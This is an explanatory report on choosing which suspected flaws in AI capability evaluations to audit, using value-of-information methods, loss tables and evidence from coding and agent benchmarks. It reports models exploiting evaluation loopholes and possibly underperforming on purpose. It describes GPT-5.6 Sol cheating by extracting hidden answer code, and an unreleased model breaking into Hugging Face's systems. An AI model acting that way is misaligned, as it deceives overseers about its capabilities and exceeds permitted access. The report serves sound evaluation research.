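# Deciding which suspected flaws in AI evaluations to audit, by their expected effect on deployment decisions

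## Evaluations, capability thresholds and the value of information

An AI evaluation is a test of what a model can do, or tends to do, and its result informs a decision about that model. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University distinguishes tests of a model's outputs alone from tests of what people can achieve with the model's help. Most capability evaluations are of the first kind, in which evaluators give the model tasks and count how many it completes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that evaluators give to many models. For example, evaluators use the benchmarks GPQA and WMDP to test knowledge of chemistry and biology. An uplift study is of the second kind, and compares how well people do a task with and without the model.

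Testing directly whether a chatbot would help with a biological attack would be dangerous, so evaluators instead measure things like the accuracy of the model's answers about laboratory protocols, or the planning time it saves in a hypothetical scenario. CSET calls such measures proxies for the risk. A high score shows that the model can supply certain information, but not whether an attacker could have found the same information on the internet.

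### From a score to a release decision

Developers connect scores to decisions through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or withholds release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a Capabilities Report assesses whether the model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report covers the protections. An internal advisory group reviews both reports and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who make the decision.

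Further evidence can change which obligations apply to a model, as happened with OpenAI's Astra in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that the coming model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company then gathered more evidence and ran additional evaluations. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra did meet the threshold, the first model to do so, and that it required stronger safeguards.

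Other developers work in a similar way. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. They also report that several companies released models that year with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

A deployment decision can also have more than two options. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses evidence about cyber capability to estimate expected harm under several release conditions, from internal use to public access. In its illustrative calibration for June 2026, only internal use was clearly within the acceptable range for the most advanced models. Access for trusted customers might also qualify, only if independent audits showed that the safeguards worked well enough.

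### Flaws and audits

An evaluation flaw is a defect in the tasks, grading, set-up or analysis that makes the reported result differ from the quantity the evaluators want to measure. Some flaws inflate the score. CSET gives the example of a model that had seen the benchmark's questions before the test. Other flaws lower the score. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes BenchGuard, an automated auditing tool that found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific tasks for AI agents. The benchmark's developers later confirmed all 12, some of which had made tasks unsolvable, so that no model could earn credit on them, however capable it was.

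The model's own behaviour can also make a score inaccurate. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. If a score is too high, the developer may add safeguards the model does not need, and if it is too low, the developer may release a dangerous model with too few.

Auditing a suspected flaw means finding out whether it is present and how large its effect is. Auditors may read the tasks and marking scripts, regrade a sample of answers, or rerun the model under a different set-up. Some of this work is now very cheap. BenchGuard, for example, audited 50 complex tasks with five models for under $15. At that price a developer could scan everything, but the tool does not yet cover tests such as web browsing and interactive tool use, its confidence and severity labels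 are uncalibrated, and experts still have to review what it finds. A scan therefore tends to increase the number of suspected flaws that the developer's existing experts have to investigate.

Audits can also be wrong, and *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes five ways an audit of a benchmark's validity can fail. In one, the auditor uses a text-matching rule to extract answers from free-form responses, so the audit measures the rule at least as much as the model. In another, the audit scores answers in a way the benchmark's designers never intended. For example, CrowS-Pairs, a test for social stereotypes, presents pairs of sentences, and a naive multiple-choice loader treats the stereotypical sentence as the correct answer. Such an audit could report a nonexistent flaw or miss a real one.

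### When information is worth having

In value-of-information analysis, information has value for a decision only if some possible finding would change what the decision-maker does. A developer using this analysis to choose which suspected flaws to audit would therefore first consider which audits could change the deployment decision, although it might seem natural to start with the flaw that makes the score most uncertain.

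Suppose the threshold is 50 and two models are awaiting release. One scores 12, but its evaluation has such serious problems that its true ability could be anywhere between 5 and 35. The other scores 48, and the only doubt is a possible grading error of at most 3 points either way. The first score is much less certain, but its whole range is below the threshold, so an audit would not change the decision to release. Correcting the second score could move it above the threshold. Whether that audit is worth commissioning depends on how likely this is, how much harm a wrong release would do and how much the audit would cost. Now suppose a third model scores 42 and its evaluation has four suspected flaws. This case is harder because the developer has to consider whether correcting any of the flaws, alone or in combination, could raise the score by eight points.

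Decision theorists have stated the positive half of this idea as a theorem. In the version given in the lecture notes *Sequential Decisions*, if a person can postpone a decision at no cost to observe an experiment, and the result might change the decision, then postponing is strictly better than deciding now. Philosophers know the general claim as Good's theorem, and not all of them accept it. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that it may be false, and that looking before acting is rational only when it is a way to make the act depend on the answer to a question. On either view, an audit that cannot affect a choice is not worth doing. The theorem covers only free evidence, but audits take money and staff time and may delay a release. To justify an audit, a developer has to estimate how much the information is worth.

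### How health systems came to price information

The most developed methods for such estimates come from health technology assessment (HTA), the formal appraisal of treatments and devices to decide whether a health system should pay for them. A payer with a fixed budget has to choose between treatments on imperfect evidence, and a wrong choice uses money that could have improved health more elsewhere. The payer can also consider funding another study first, but patients may go without a good treatment in the meantime. If it adopts the treatment early, it may spend unrecoverable money on equipment or buildings for a treatment that later disappoints. As a compromise, some systems cover the treatment only for patients who take part in the research.

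*Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) introduces the method for people who make these choices. It is the first report of a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics and outcomes research. One figure illustrates the difference between an uncertain result and an uncertain decision. The horizontal axis shows the extra health a technology might bring, the vertical axis shows its extra cost, and a sloping line marks the most the payer will spend per unit of health. Each technology appears as a cloud of points, one for each way its costs and effects might turn out. The cloud for technology A is wide, but it lies entirely on one side of the line, so the payer knows what to do. Better evidence could change the choice only for technology B, whose cloud is compact but straddles the line.

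The measures health economists use today to value information descend from Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), which was written for people who must act under uncertainty but can first run an experiment. The book uses Bayesian decision theory, in which a person assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world and numerical values to the consequences, then picks the act with the highest expected value. It distinguishes choosing an act once the results are in from choosing an experiment beforehand, which it calls preposterior analysis. The analyst lists the results an experiment could produce, works out the best act after each, and averages the payoffs of those acts, weighting each by the probability of the result that leads to it. The experiment is worth running if this average exceeds the expected payoff of acting at once by more than the experiment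 costs. The book also distinguishes the value of perfect information from the value of what a sample can reveal, and calls the second value minus the sample's cost the "net gain of sampling".

Raiffa (2002) recalls in his memoir, *Decision Analysis*, that Harvard Business School asked Schlaifer, a classical Greek scholar by training, to teach statistics after its only statistician retired. Schlaifer read the standard works without a guide and decided they were wrong to separate the study of uncertainty from the decisions it should serve. The 1961 book also criticizes practitioners for regarding their customary cut-offs, .05 and .95, with the "superstitious awe" that other people keep for the number 13. By the mid-1960s, Raiffa was working with a physician, William Schwartz, on decisions in clinical medicine.

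Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, applied the approach to evaluating health technologies. Fenwick and colleagues credit him, along with David Meltzer two years later, with formalising it as a way to set research priorities. On this view, a risk-neutral payer should adopt the treatment with the highest expected payoff, however uncertain that payoff is. Uncertainty matters when the payer separately decides whether to gather more evidence for a future decision, which depends on both the probability and the consequences of a mistake. An AI developer can likewise separate the question of which release option looks best on present evidence from the question of whether to audit first.

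### A worked example

Fenwick and colleagues illustrate the calculation with three treatments, X, Y and Z, and five equally likely ways the uncertainty could resolve. They measure payoffs in net health benefit, which is the health a treatment produces minus the health the same money would have produced elsewhere.

| Possible outcome | X | Y | Z | Best choice | Payoff of best choice | Loss from choosing Y |
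|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 12 | 15 | Z | 15 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 11 | 9 | X | 16 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 14 | 11 | Y | 14 | 0 |
| 4 | 13 | 11 | 10 | X | 13 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 17 | 15 | Y | 17 | 0 |
| Mean | 11 | 13 | 12 | | 15 | 2 |

Treatment Y has the highest mean, 13 units, so a payer who must decide today should choose it, even though it is the wrong choice in three of the five rows. A payer who knew in advance which row was true could always pick the best treatment and would average 15 units. Perfect information is therefore worth 2 units per person, which is also the average loss from choosing Y, shown in the last column.

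The 60% chance of error is by itself a poor guide to what information is worth. If Y had fallen short by 0.1 units in each of the three rows where it loses, the chance of error would still be 60%, but perfect information would be worth only 0.06 units per person.

A finding about a treatment helps every patient for whom the payer makes the same choice. Fenwick and colleagues assume 100 patients a year for five years, which comes to 943 units of health after they discount future benefits, or about $47 million at $50,000 per unit. The payer can rule out any research that would cost more than this. Research that would cost less may still not be worth doing, because no real study removes all uncertainty.

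### Four measures of value

The 2 units per person in the table are an expected value of perfect information (EVPI), the expected gain from removing all uncertainty before deciding. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the expected gain from learning one unknown, or one group of unknowns, for certain. For an evaluation, that might mean learning whether the test questions had leaked into the training data, without resolving any other doubt. Fenwick and colleagues caution that the most uncertain quantity may not have the highest EVPPI, because a very uncertain quantity may have no bearing on the choice.

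Real studies reduce uncertainty without removing it. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected gain from a particular study of this kind. The expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS) is the EVSI, summed over every decision the study informs, minus the study's full cost.

The task force's report illustrates these measures with bags of money. One of five bags holds $100 and the rest are empty. A blind choice is worth $20 on average and a fully informed one $100, so the EVPI is $80. If the player can look into only three bags, they find the money 60% of the time and otherwise have an even chance of picking the right bag from the remaining two. The expected payoff is then $80, so the EVSI is $60. If looking costs $10 plus $5 per bag, the total cost is $25 and the ENBS is $35. Information is worth more when the stakes are larger. In a version with two bags, raising the prize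 from $100 to $1,000 increases the EVPI from $50 to $500.

Few people have applied these measures to audits of AI evaluations. The closest work deals with related decisions. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) uses EVPI and EVSI to decide which AI pilot projects to fund, and does not recommend a pilot whose EVSI is below its cost unless there is an independent reason to run it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives a release rule for red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, from how much worse an unsafe deployment is than a needless delay. A regulator who started from even odds and considered an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as a needless delay would need a sample of at least 915 if the harm rate were 1 in 100, and at least 92,097 if it were 1 in 10,000. Neither paper ranks suspected evaluation flaws for audit.

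Much of the structure carries over, with release options replacing treatments and each row of the table representing one possibility for the model's true ability. The probabilities are harder to obtain, because a developer may have little data on how often a given kind of flaw occurs or how far it moves a score. Health economists have the same problem with new treatments. Fenwick and colleagues advise them to ask experts for a probability distribution, and to make it wide where little is known, because leaving an uncertain quantity out of the analysis amounts to treating it as certain.

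## Setting out the deployment decision and the cost of each mistake

The treatments example came with a table of payoffs. A developer choosing which flaws to audit has to create an equivalent table, and should do so before looking at any flaw. Someone who already knows that an audit would delay a launch can easily lower their estimate of how bad a mistake would be until the audit looks unnecessary. Once the table is settled, people can argue about how likely a flaw is without reopening how bad a wrong release would be.

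The record should name the decision-maker, the deadline and the options. For each option, it should give the cost if the model is above the threshold and the cost if it is below.

### Who decides, by when and between which options

Information is useful only to someone who could act on it, so the record should name whoever makes the final decision. At OpenAI, the company's leadership decides, and the Safety Advisory Group advises it. The group can find that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for what OpenAI calls a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. If the leaders would release the model whatever the group recommended, an audit could improve the recommendation without affecting whether the model is released.

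The decision date limits which audits are useful. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. OpenAI confirmed the finding 25 days later. A two-month audit would have finished too late to inform that determination, though it might have informed later ones.

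The usual options are to release with standard safeguards, release with heightened safeguards, restrict access to certain users, or delay. The developer has to define each option precisely enough to estimate its consequences. For example, the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The document was not enough to estimate the consequences of releasing with Critical safeguards, because OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards.

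The record should also identify the stage of release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model in internal use can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, and OpenAI treats the move to internal use as a large change in risk. Giving staff access is therefore a separate decision with its own table of costs, and an evaluation flaw might matter for that decision but not for the public release, or vice versa.

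Delay differs from the other options because the developer still has to choose one of them afterwards. If the developer delays to wait for an audit, the lost revenue and the inconvenience to users are part of the cost of the audit. An analyst who also entered them in the table would count them twice.

### What triggers a threshold in current frameworks

In the running example, a model is above the threshold if its true ability is above 50. Real frameworks rely more on judgement and differ on whether doubt about a model's ability is enough to bring in stronger safeguards.

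Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a level of performance that OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. The advisory group then weighs all the evidence, including how robust the test methods are, so it can already take a suspected evaluation flaw into account. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on ability, because users may later find better ways to draw out what the model can do. If a model might be deliberately underperforming, the framework suggests either overcoming this or using a conservative upper bound on its score. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, reports that developers' safety policies commonly include an intention not to underestimate a model's full capabilities.

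The framework also has OpenAI begin work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. OpenAI went further with Astra. Because it could not rule out Critical capability, it paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all the model's uses as an agent. Doubt alone was enough to change how OpenAI developed the model before the formal designation, which came after more testing.

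OpenAI's later documents put more of the burden of proof on the developer. Under the November paper, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may stop training or withhold release if the evidence is insufficient. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation, an "aspirational north star". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was also rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*.

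How an audit can help depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a developer releases a model unless someone shows it to be dangerous, an audit is useful mainly when it finds that a score understates the danger. If the developer has to show that the model is safe, an unresolved flaw counts against release, so an audit can help by showing that the evaluation is sound.

Anthropic's policy has changed considerably. The first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to be deployed under the existing safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise the model needed stronger safeguards and a follow-up assessment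 to confirm that it did not need even stronger ones. A model could therefore need more protection because Anthropic could not show that it was far enough from the thresholds, even if no one had shown that it had crossed one.

Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It makes Risk Reports central and includes provisions for external review.

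The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. The company runs "early warning" evaluations with alert thresholds set to flag a model before it reaches one of these levels. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses it more closely and prepares a response plan. Doubt about whether a model has reached a critical level can therefore be enough to trigger a review, but the company requires an approved safety case before general release only if it finds that the model has reached that level.

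The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on capabilities, and decide in advance how much risk they will accept. They must also include a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that testers failed to draw out the model's full ability. A model just below a tier may therefore fail the test because the measurement is uncertain, and an audit that reduced the uncertainty might justify a smaller margin. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's processes under the Act to models it has deployed externally, and in some cases to internal models that might circumvent oversight.

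All four frameworks allow for uncertainty, but none of the rules described here specifies how likely a model must be to exceed the threshold before the developer has to act. "Cannot rule out" could mean a 1% chance to one reviewer and a 20% chance to another. The loss table gives the probability at which to act.

### When a forecast triggers the safeguards

Safeguards can also depend on a forecast, which affects the value of an audit. The *Preparedness Framework* requires additional safeguards during development for models that have reached Critical capability and for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. A model can reach that level for AI self-improvement by speeding up research so that a generational advance, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. The model must sustain that pace for several months. In March 2025, Anthropic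 also set a separate threshold for models able to accelerate AI development dramatically.

An audit of a current measurement can change a forecast only by changing the predicted trend. Suppose an evaluation overstated the latest model's research ability by five points. If it had also overstated every earlier model's score by five points, correcting the error would leave the rate of improvement the same, and perhaps the forecast too. An error that grew from one model to the next would matter more, because correcting it would make progress look slower. This could happen if newer models had seen more of the test questions in training. Evidence that progress was even faster than the developer believed would leave the requirement in place, though the developer might need new safeguards sooner.

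The most useful audits for this decision therefore test the forecast. For instance, an auditor could compare the developer's earlier forecasts with what its models later did.

A forecast that a model will meet the self-improvement threshold also depends on two inferences that an auditor could examine. The first is that a model that does well on well-specified tasks, which evaluators can score easily, will also do well at research in general, where much of the work is deciding what to try. The second is that the model is the cause of any faster improvement. The threshold counts only a speed-up that the model causes, and a developer might also improve faster by using more computing power or hiring more people.

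Current measurements still matter for other choices, such as whether a particular model is safe to release publicly. A developer in this position should write a separate record for each decision, because an audit with no value for one decision might be very valuable for another.

### The losses in the running example

In the invented example, a model has scored 42 against a threshold of 50 and the developer is choosing between standard and heightened safeguards. The losses, in millions of dollars, are:

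| | Model above the threshold | Model below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safeguards | 100 | 0 |
| Heightened safeguards | 0 | 10 |

Each entry is the extra loss from choosing an option instead of the best one for a model of that ability, as in the last column of the treatments table. The best option therefore has an entry of zero even when it costs something. Suppose heightened safeguards cost 10 to run, whatever the model's ability. If the model is above the threshold, the expected harm might be 125 under standard safeguards and 15 under heightened ones. Adding the running cost brings the heightened total to 25, so choosing standard safeguards loses an extra 100. If the model is below the threshold and would do no serious harm either way, heightened safeguards waste the 10 they cost.

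OpenAI's experience suggests what the smaller figure should include. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring of training and evaluation added roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. At that rate, a developer spending $50 million to run such models would pay about $10 million more. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Those delays may have cost far more than the monitoring, though they were partly a response to a separate incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. A real table should also include the harm to legitimate users, such as security researchers who cannot get the model's help in finding flaws to repair.

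The larger figure combines the size of a possible harm with the chance that heightened safeguards would prevent it. OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or if the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. If heightened safeguards removed a 1% chance of $200 billion in damage, the expected loss from omitting them would be $2 billion, 20 times the figure in the example. The 100 in the table is therefore modest compared with the harms that developers say they want to prevent.

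The table should include only harm that depends on the decision. If another developer has already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, attackers may be able to do the same damage without this one. The *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards in such a case, but only if OpenAI judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledges the change publicly and remains more protective than the other developer. The losses should include harm to people outside the company, even though the company may bear only part of it.

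### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that the model is above the threshold. Standard safeguards are a mistake only if it is, so their expected loss is 100*p*. Heightened safeguards are a mistake only if the model is below the threshold, so their expected loss is 10(1 − *p*). The two options are equally good when

100*p* = 10(1 − *p*), so 110*p* = 10 and *p* = 10/110, or about 9.1%.

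The break-even probability is 9.1%. If the chance that the model is above the threshold were 5%, standard safeguards would have an expected loss of 5 and heightened ones a loss of 9.5, so the developer should choose standard safeguards. At 20%, the losses would be 20 and 8, and the developer should choose heightened safeguards. Heightened safeguards can therefore be the better choice even when the model is probably below the threshold. The score of 42 does not determine the choice unless a fixed rule requires the developer to go by the reported score.

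In general, if the loss from too few safeguards is *r* times the loss from needless ones, the break-even probability is 1/(1 + *r*).

| Ratio of the two losses | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 16.7% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 50 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

The ratio also determines which audit findings could change the decision. Suppose a developer believes there is a 3% chance that the model is above the threshold. With a ratio of 10, the developer would choose standard safeguards, and an audit could change that only by raising the probability above 9.1%, so a flaw that might have depressed the score is worth investigating. With a ratio of 50, the developer would choose heightened safeguards, and an audit could change that only by lowering the probability below 2.0%. The developer would then be more interested in evidence that the score was accurate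 or too high.

A third option can create a second break-even point. Suppose the developer could also restrict the model to vetted customers, with a loss of 40 if the model is above the threshold and 4 if it is below. Standard safeguards would then be best if the probability that the model is above the threshold is under 6.25%, restricted access between 6.25% and about 13%, and heightened safeguards above that. An audit that moved the probability from 5% to 8% would change the choice among these three options, but not between the original two. Omitting a realistic option can therefore make a useful audit look worthless. The running example uses only two options to keep the later calculations easy to follow.

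### Why a capability threshold does not supply the losses

Health economists also use the word threshold, but for an exchange rate between money and health. At a threshold of $50,000 per unit of health, a treatment that costs an extra $10,000 uses money that could have produced 0.2 units elsewhere. If the treatment produces 0.3 units, adopting it gains 0.1 units. If it actually produces only 0.15, adopting it loses 0.05. The payer can therefore use the same threshold to make the decision and, given the treatment's costs and effects, to calculate the size of a mistake.

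A capability threshold doesn't convert a model's score into an amount of harm. If the threshold is 50 and a model's true ability is 53, the developer knows that the model needs heightened safeguards, but not how much harm would follow without them. The harm could also differ between two models with the same score. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, cannot take them back if the model turns out to be dangerous, while one that provides access through its own servers can add safeguards later. These two developers could therefore share a threshold of 50 and still need very different loss tables.

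The developer therefore has to state the losses separately and decide whether one figure is enough for every model above the threshold. A model at 51 may be much less dangerous than one at 80, in which case the table could have several columns for different levels of ability. The single figure of 100 in the example assumes the same harm at every level above 50, which simplifies the calculation but makes errors close to the threshold look as serious as large ones.

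### When nobody will put a figure on severe harm

The choice between the two release options depends only on the ratio of the losses. The analysis can therefore proceed even if the people responsible for a release refuse to put a monetary value on deaths, or consider any estimate of a catastrophe's probability too speculative.

The analyst can obtain the ratio by asking the decision-makers how likely it must be that the model is above the threshold before they would choose heightened safeguards. If they answer 2%, they are treating a dangerous release as 49 times as bad as needless safeguards, since 98 divided by 2 is 49. If they have already agreed on a rule such as "no standard release if the chance exceeds 1%", the rule implies a ratio of 99, which is close to the 100 that *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* used for its regulator. People may answer such questions inconsistently,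 so the analyst should ask in more than one way and show them what each answer implies.

The developer needs an estimate of at least one of the losses in dollars, because the ratio of the two losses is not enough to show whether an audit is worth its price. Multiplying both losses by ten would leave the break-even probability at 9.1% but make a correct decision worth ten times as much. The cost of needless safeguards is easier to estimate, from computing bills, staff time and forgone sales. If that cost is $10 million and the ratio is 49, the implied loss from a dangerous release is $490 million. Decision-makers should confirm that they accept this figure, since they have indirectly put a value on a catastrophe.

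If the group cannot agree on a single ratio, the analyst can use a range. Ratios from 5 to 50 give break-even probabilities from 16.7% down to 2.0%. Everyone should then favour heightened safeguards if the model has a 30% chance of being above the threshold, and standard safeguards if the chance is 1%. At 5% they would disagree, and the analyst could calculate the loss at which the choice changes. If needless safeguards cost $10 million, their expected loss at 5% is $9.5 million, so heightened safeguards are better if a dangerous release would cost more than $190 million. The group then has to judge only whether the harm would be above or below that figure, which it may be able to do even if its members would never agree on an exact amount.

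## Estimating how likely each flaw is and how far it moves the result

In the running example, heightened safeguards are the better choice if the chance that the model is above the threshold exceeds 9.1%. The reported score of 42 is not enough to estimate that chance, which also depends on what might be wrong with the evaluation. To estimate it, the developer can keep a flaw register, which lists each suspected flaw with estimates of how likely it is and how far it would move the score.

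Each entry in the register needs the probability that the flaw is present, the direction and size of its effect on the score, and any dependence on other entries. The size should be in the same units as the threshold. For example, correcting a flaw that lowers the score by 12 points would clearly close an eight-point gap to the threshold, but "the grading looks unreliable" is too vague to compare with that gap. The register should also give the evidence behind each figure, so that a colleague who learns something new can revise it.

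| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | Effect on the reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Broken or overly strict grading | Correct answers fail, or no answer can pass | Too low |
| Lenient grading | Wrong or incomplete answers pass | Too high |
| Contamination | The model saw the test answers in training | Too high |
| Weak elicitation | The evaluators did not help the model do its best | Too low |
| Cheating | The model breaks the rules to get a pass | Too high if evaluators count it as success, perhaps too low if they count it as failure |
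| Crashed runs | Technical failures count as wrong answers | Too low |
| Mistakes in the analysis | The statistics misrepresent the results | Either |

### Grading flaws and contamination in two coding benchmarks

The most detailed evidence on grading comes from two audits OpenAI carried out in 2026. Both covered benchmarks that take their tasks from the histories of software projects. The model reads a description of a bug or a new feature and writes a code change, and hidden tests determine whether the change passes.

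The first audit was of SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems. OpenAI had already screened the benchmark in 2024, when three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates and the company removed those with flaws. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), by the time of the audit the best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported.

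The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests were too strict, so a correct solution could fail over an implementation detail. For example, one set of tests imports a function, `get_annotation`, that the problem description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. In one case, the description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests come from a code change that fixed three bugs.

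The reviewers found about 82 flawed problems, which is 59.4% of those they examined and 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. They did not examine the other 362. OpenAI's selection rule concentrated impossible problems in the sample, because o3 would keep failing them. The same rule would tend to leave out problems with lenient tests, because o3 would probably have passed those every time. The audit therefore gives a minimum for flaws that lower scores and is a poor guide to flaws that raise them.

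OpenAI also found contamination. It used GPT-5 to prompt three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and in its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

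Contamination can therefore cancel out some of the effect of strict grading. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 problems, a score of 80%. If it failed all 82 flawed problems, then all 400 passes were on the remaining 418, a score of 95.7%. If it instead passed 31 of the flawed problems because it had memorized their answers, it passed only 369 of the remaining 418, or 88.3%. A developer who treated the two flaws as unrelated would overestimate the corrected score by about seven points.

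After the first audit, OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes this second audit, in which an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents then ran the flagged tasks' tests and inspected their code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and that review found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

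Those counts are 70% and 87% of the flagged tasks. The 445 tasks that passed the filter got no deeper review, so any flaws it missed would add to the total.

OpenAI found four kinds of defect. Overly strict tests, prompts that omit requirements, and prompts that point the model towards the wrong behaviour mainly lower scores, while tests that check too little of the requested feature raise them. The engineers and the agent pipeline differed most on this last kind. For 9.4% of the benchmark, it was the label the engineers chose most often, against 4.1% for the agent pipeline, so a developer relying on the agents alone would have underestimated how much of the benchmark could make a model look too capable.

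Models can also pass broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If the engineers were right, a model that failed every broken task could have scored at most 65.9%, so the best models must have passed at least 105 broken tasks, whether through lenient tests, good guesses about unstated requirements, memory or cheating. Knowing that a third of the tasks are broken is therefore not enough to tell how far the score is wrong, or even in which direction. To find out, an auditor has to regrade the model's answers on those tasks.

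### Weak elicitation and crashed runs

Evaluators usually run a model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and organises its work into steps. A poor scaffold can make a model score far below its ability. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 56% of the time with the worst scaffold and 84% with the best, a gap of 28 points. The gap was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and only 6 for GPT-5.5. The simplest scaffold had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

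On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model had the largest gap, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. A developer therefore cannot assume this flaw will shrink as its models improve.

A second measure comes from *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), in which stronger models wrote scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The scaffolds raised the weaker model's average score over four benchmarks from 48.8% to 76.3%, and all 57 runs beat the original score.

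Both studies measure the gain over a weak starting point, so a developer that has already spent weeks improving its scaffold should expect a smaller gain. Published scores often give little help in estimating how much smaller, because researchers seldom describe their settings. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

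Crashed runs also lower a score if the evaluators count them as wrong answers. Some of Starace's runs with Anthropic models crashed because Anthropic's servers returned an error code that the company's own software could not read. The fault mostly affected the two better scaffolds. Counting the crashed runs as failures, rather than excluding them, halved the gap for Opus 4.7 on the harder questions to 14 points. An evaluator who had not noticed the crashes would have underestimated the effect of elicitation.

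If the crashed runs would have succeeded as often as the others, the evaluator can correct for crashes by dividing the score by the share of runs that finished. If 7% of runs crashed, a score of 42 becomes 42/0.93, or about 45. This raises the score too much if the crashes were mostly on hard tasks. A few of Starace's runs failed because the accumulated text exceeded the model's limit, which is more likely on a long task than a short one.

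### Cheating

A model cheats when it gets a pass by exploiting a fault in the test or breaking its rules. How far cheating moves the result can depend on how the evaluators score it. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model's cheating included extracting hidden source code that contained an expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

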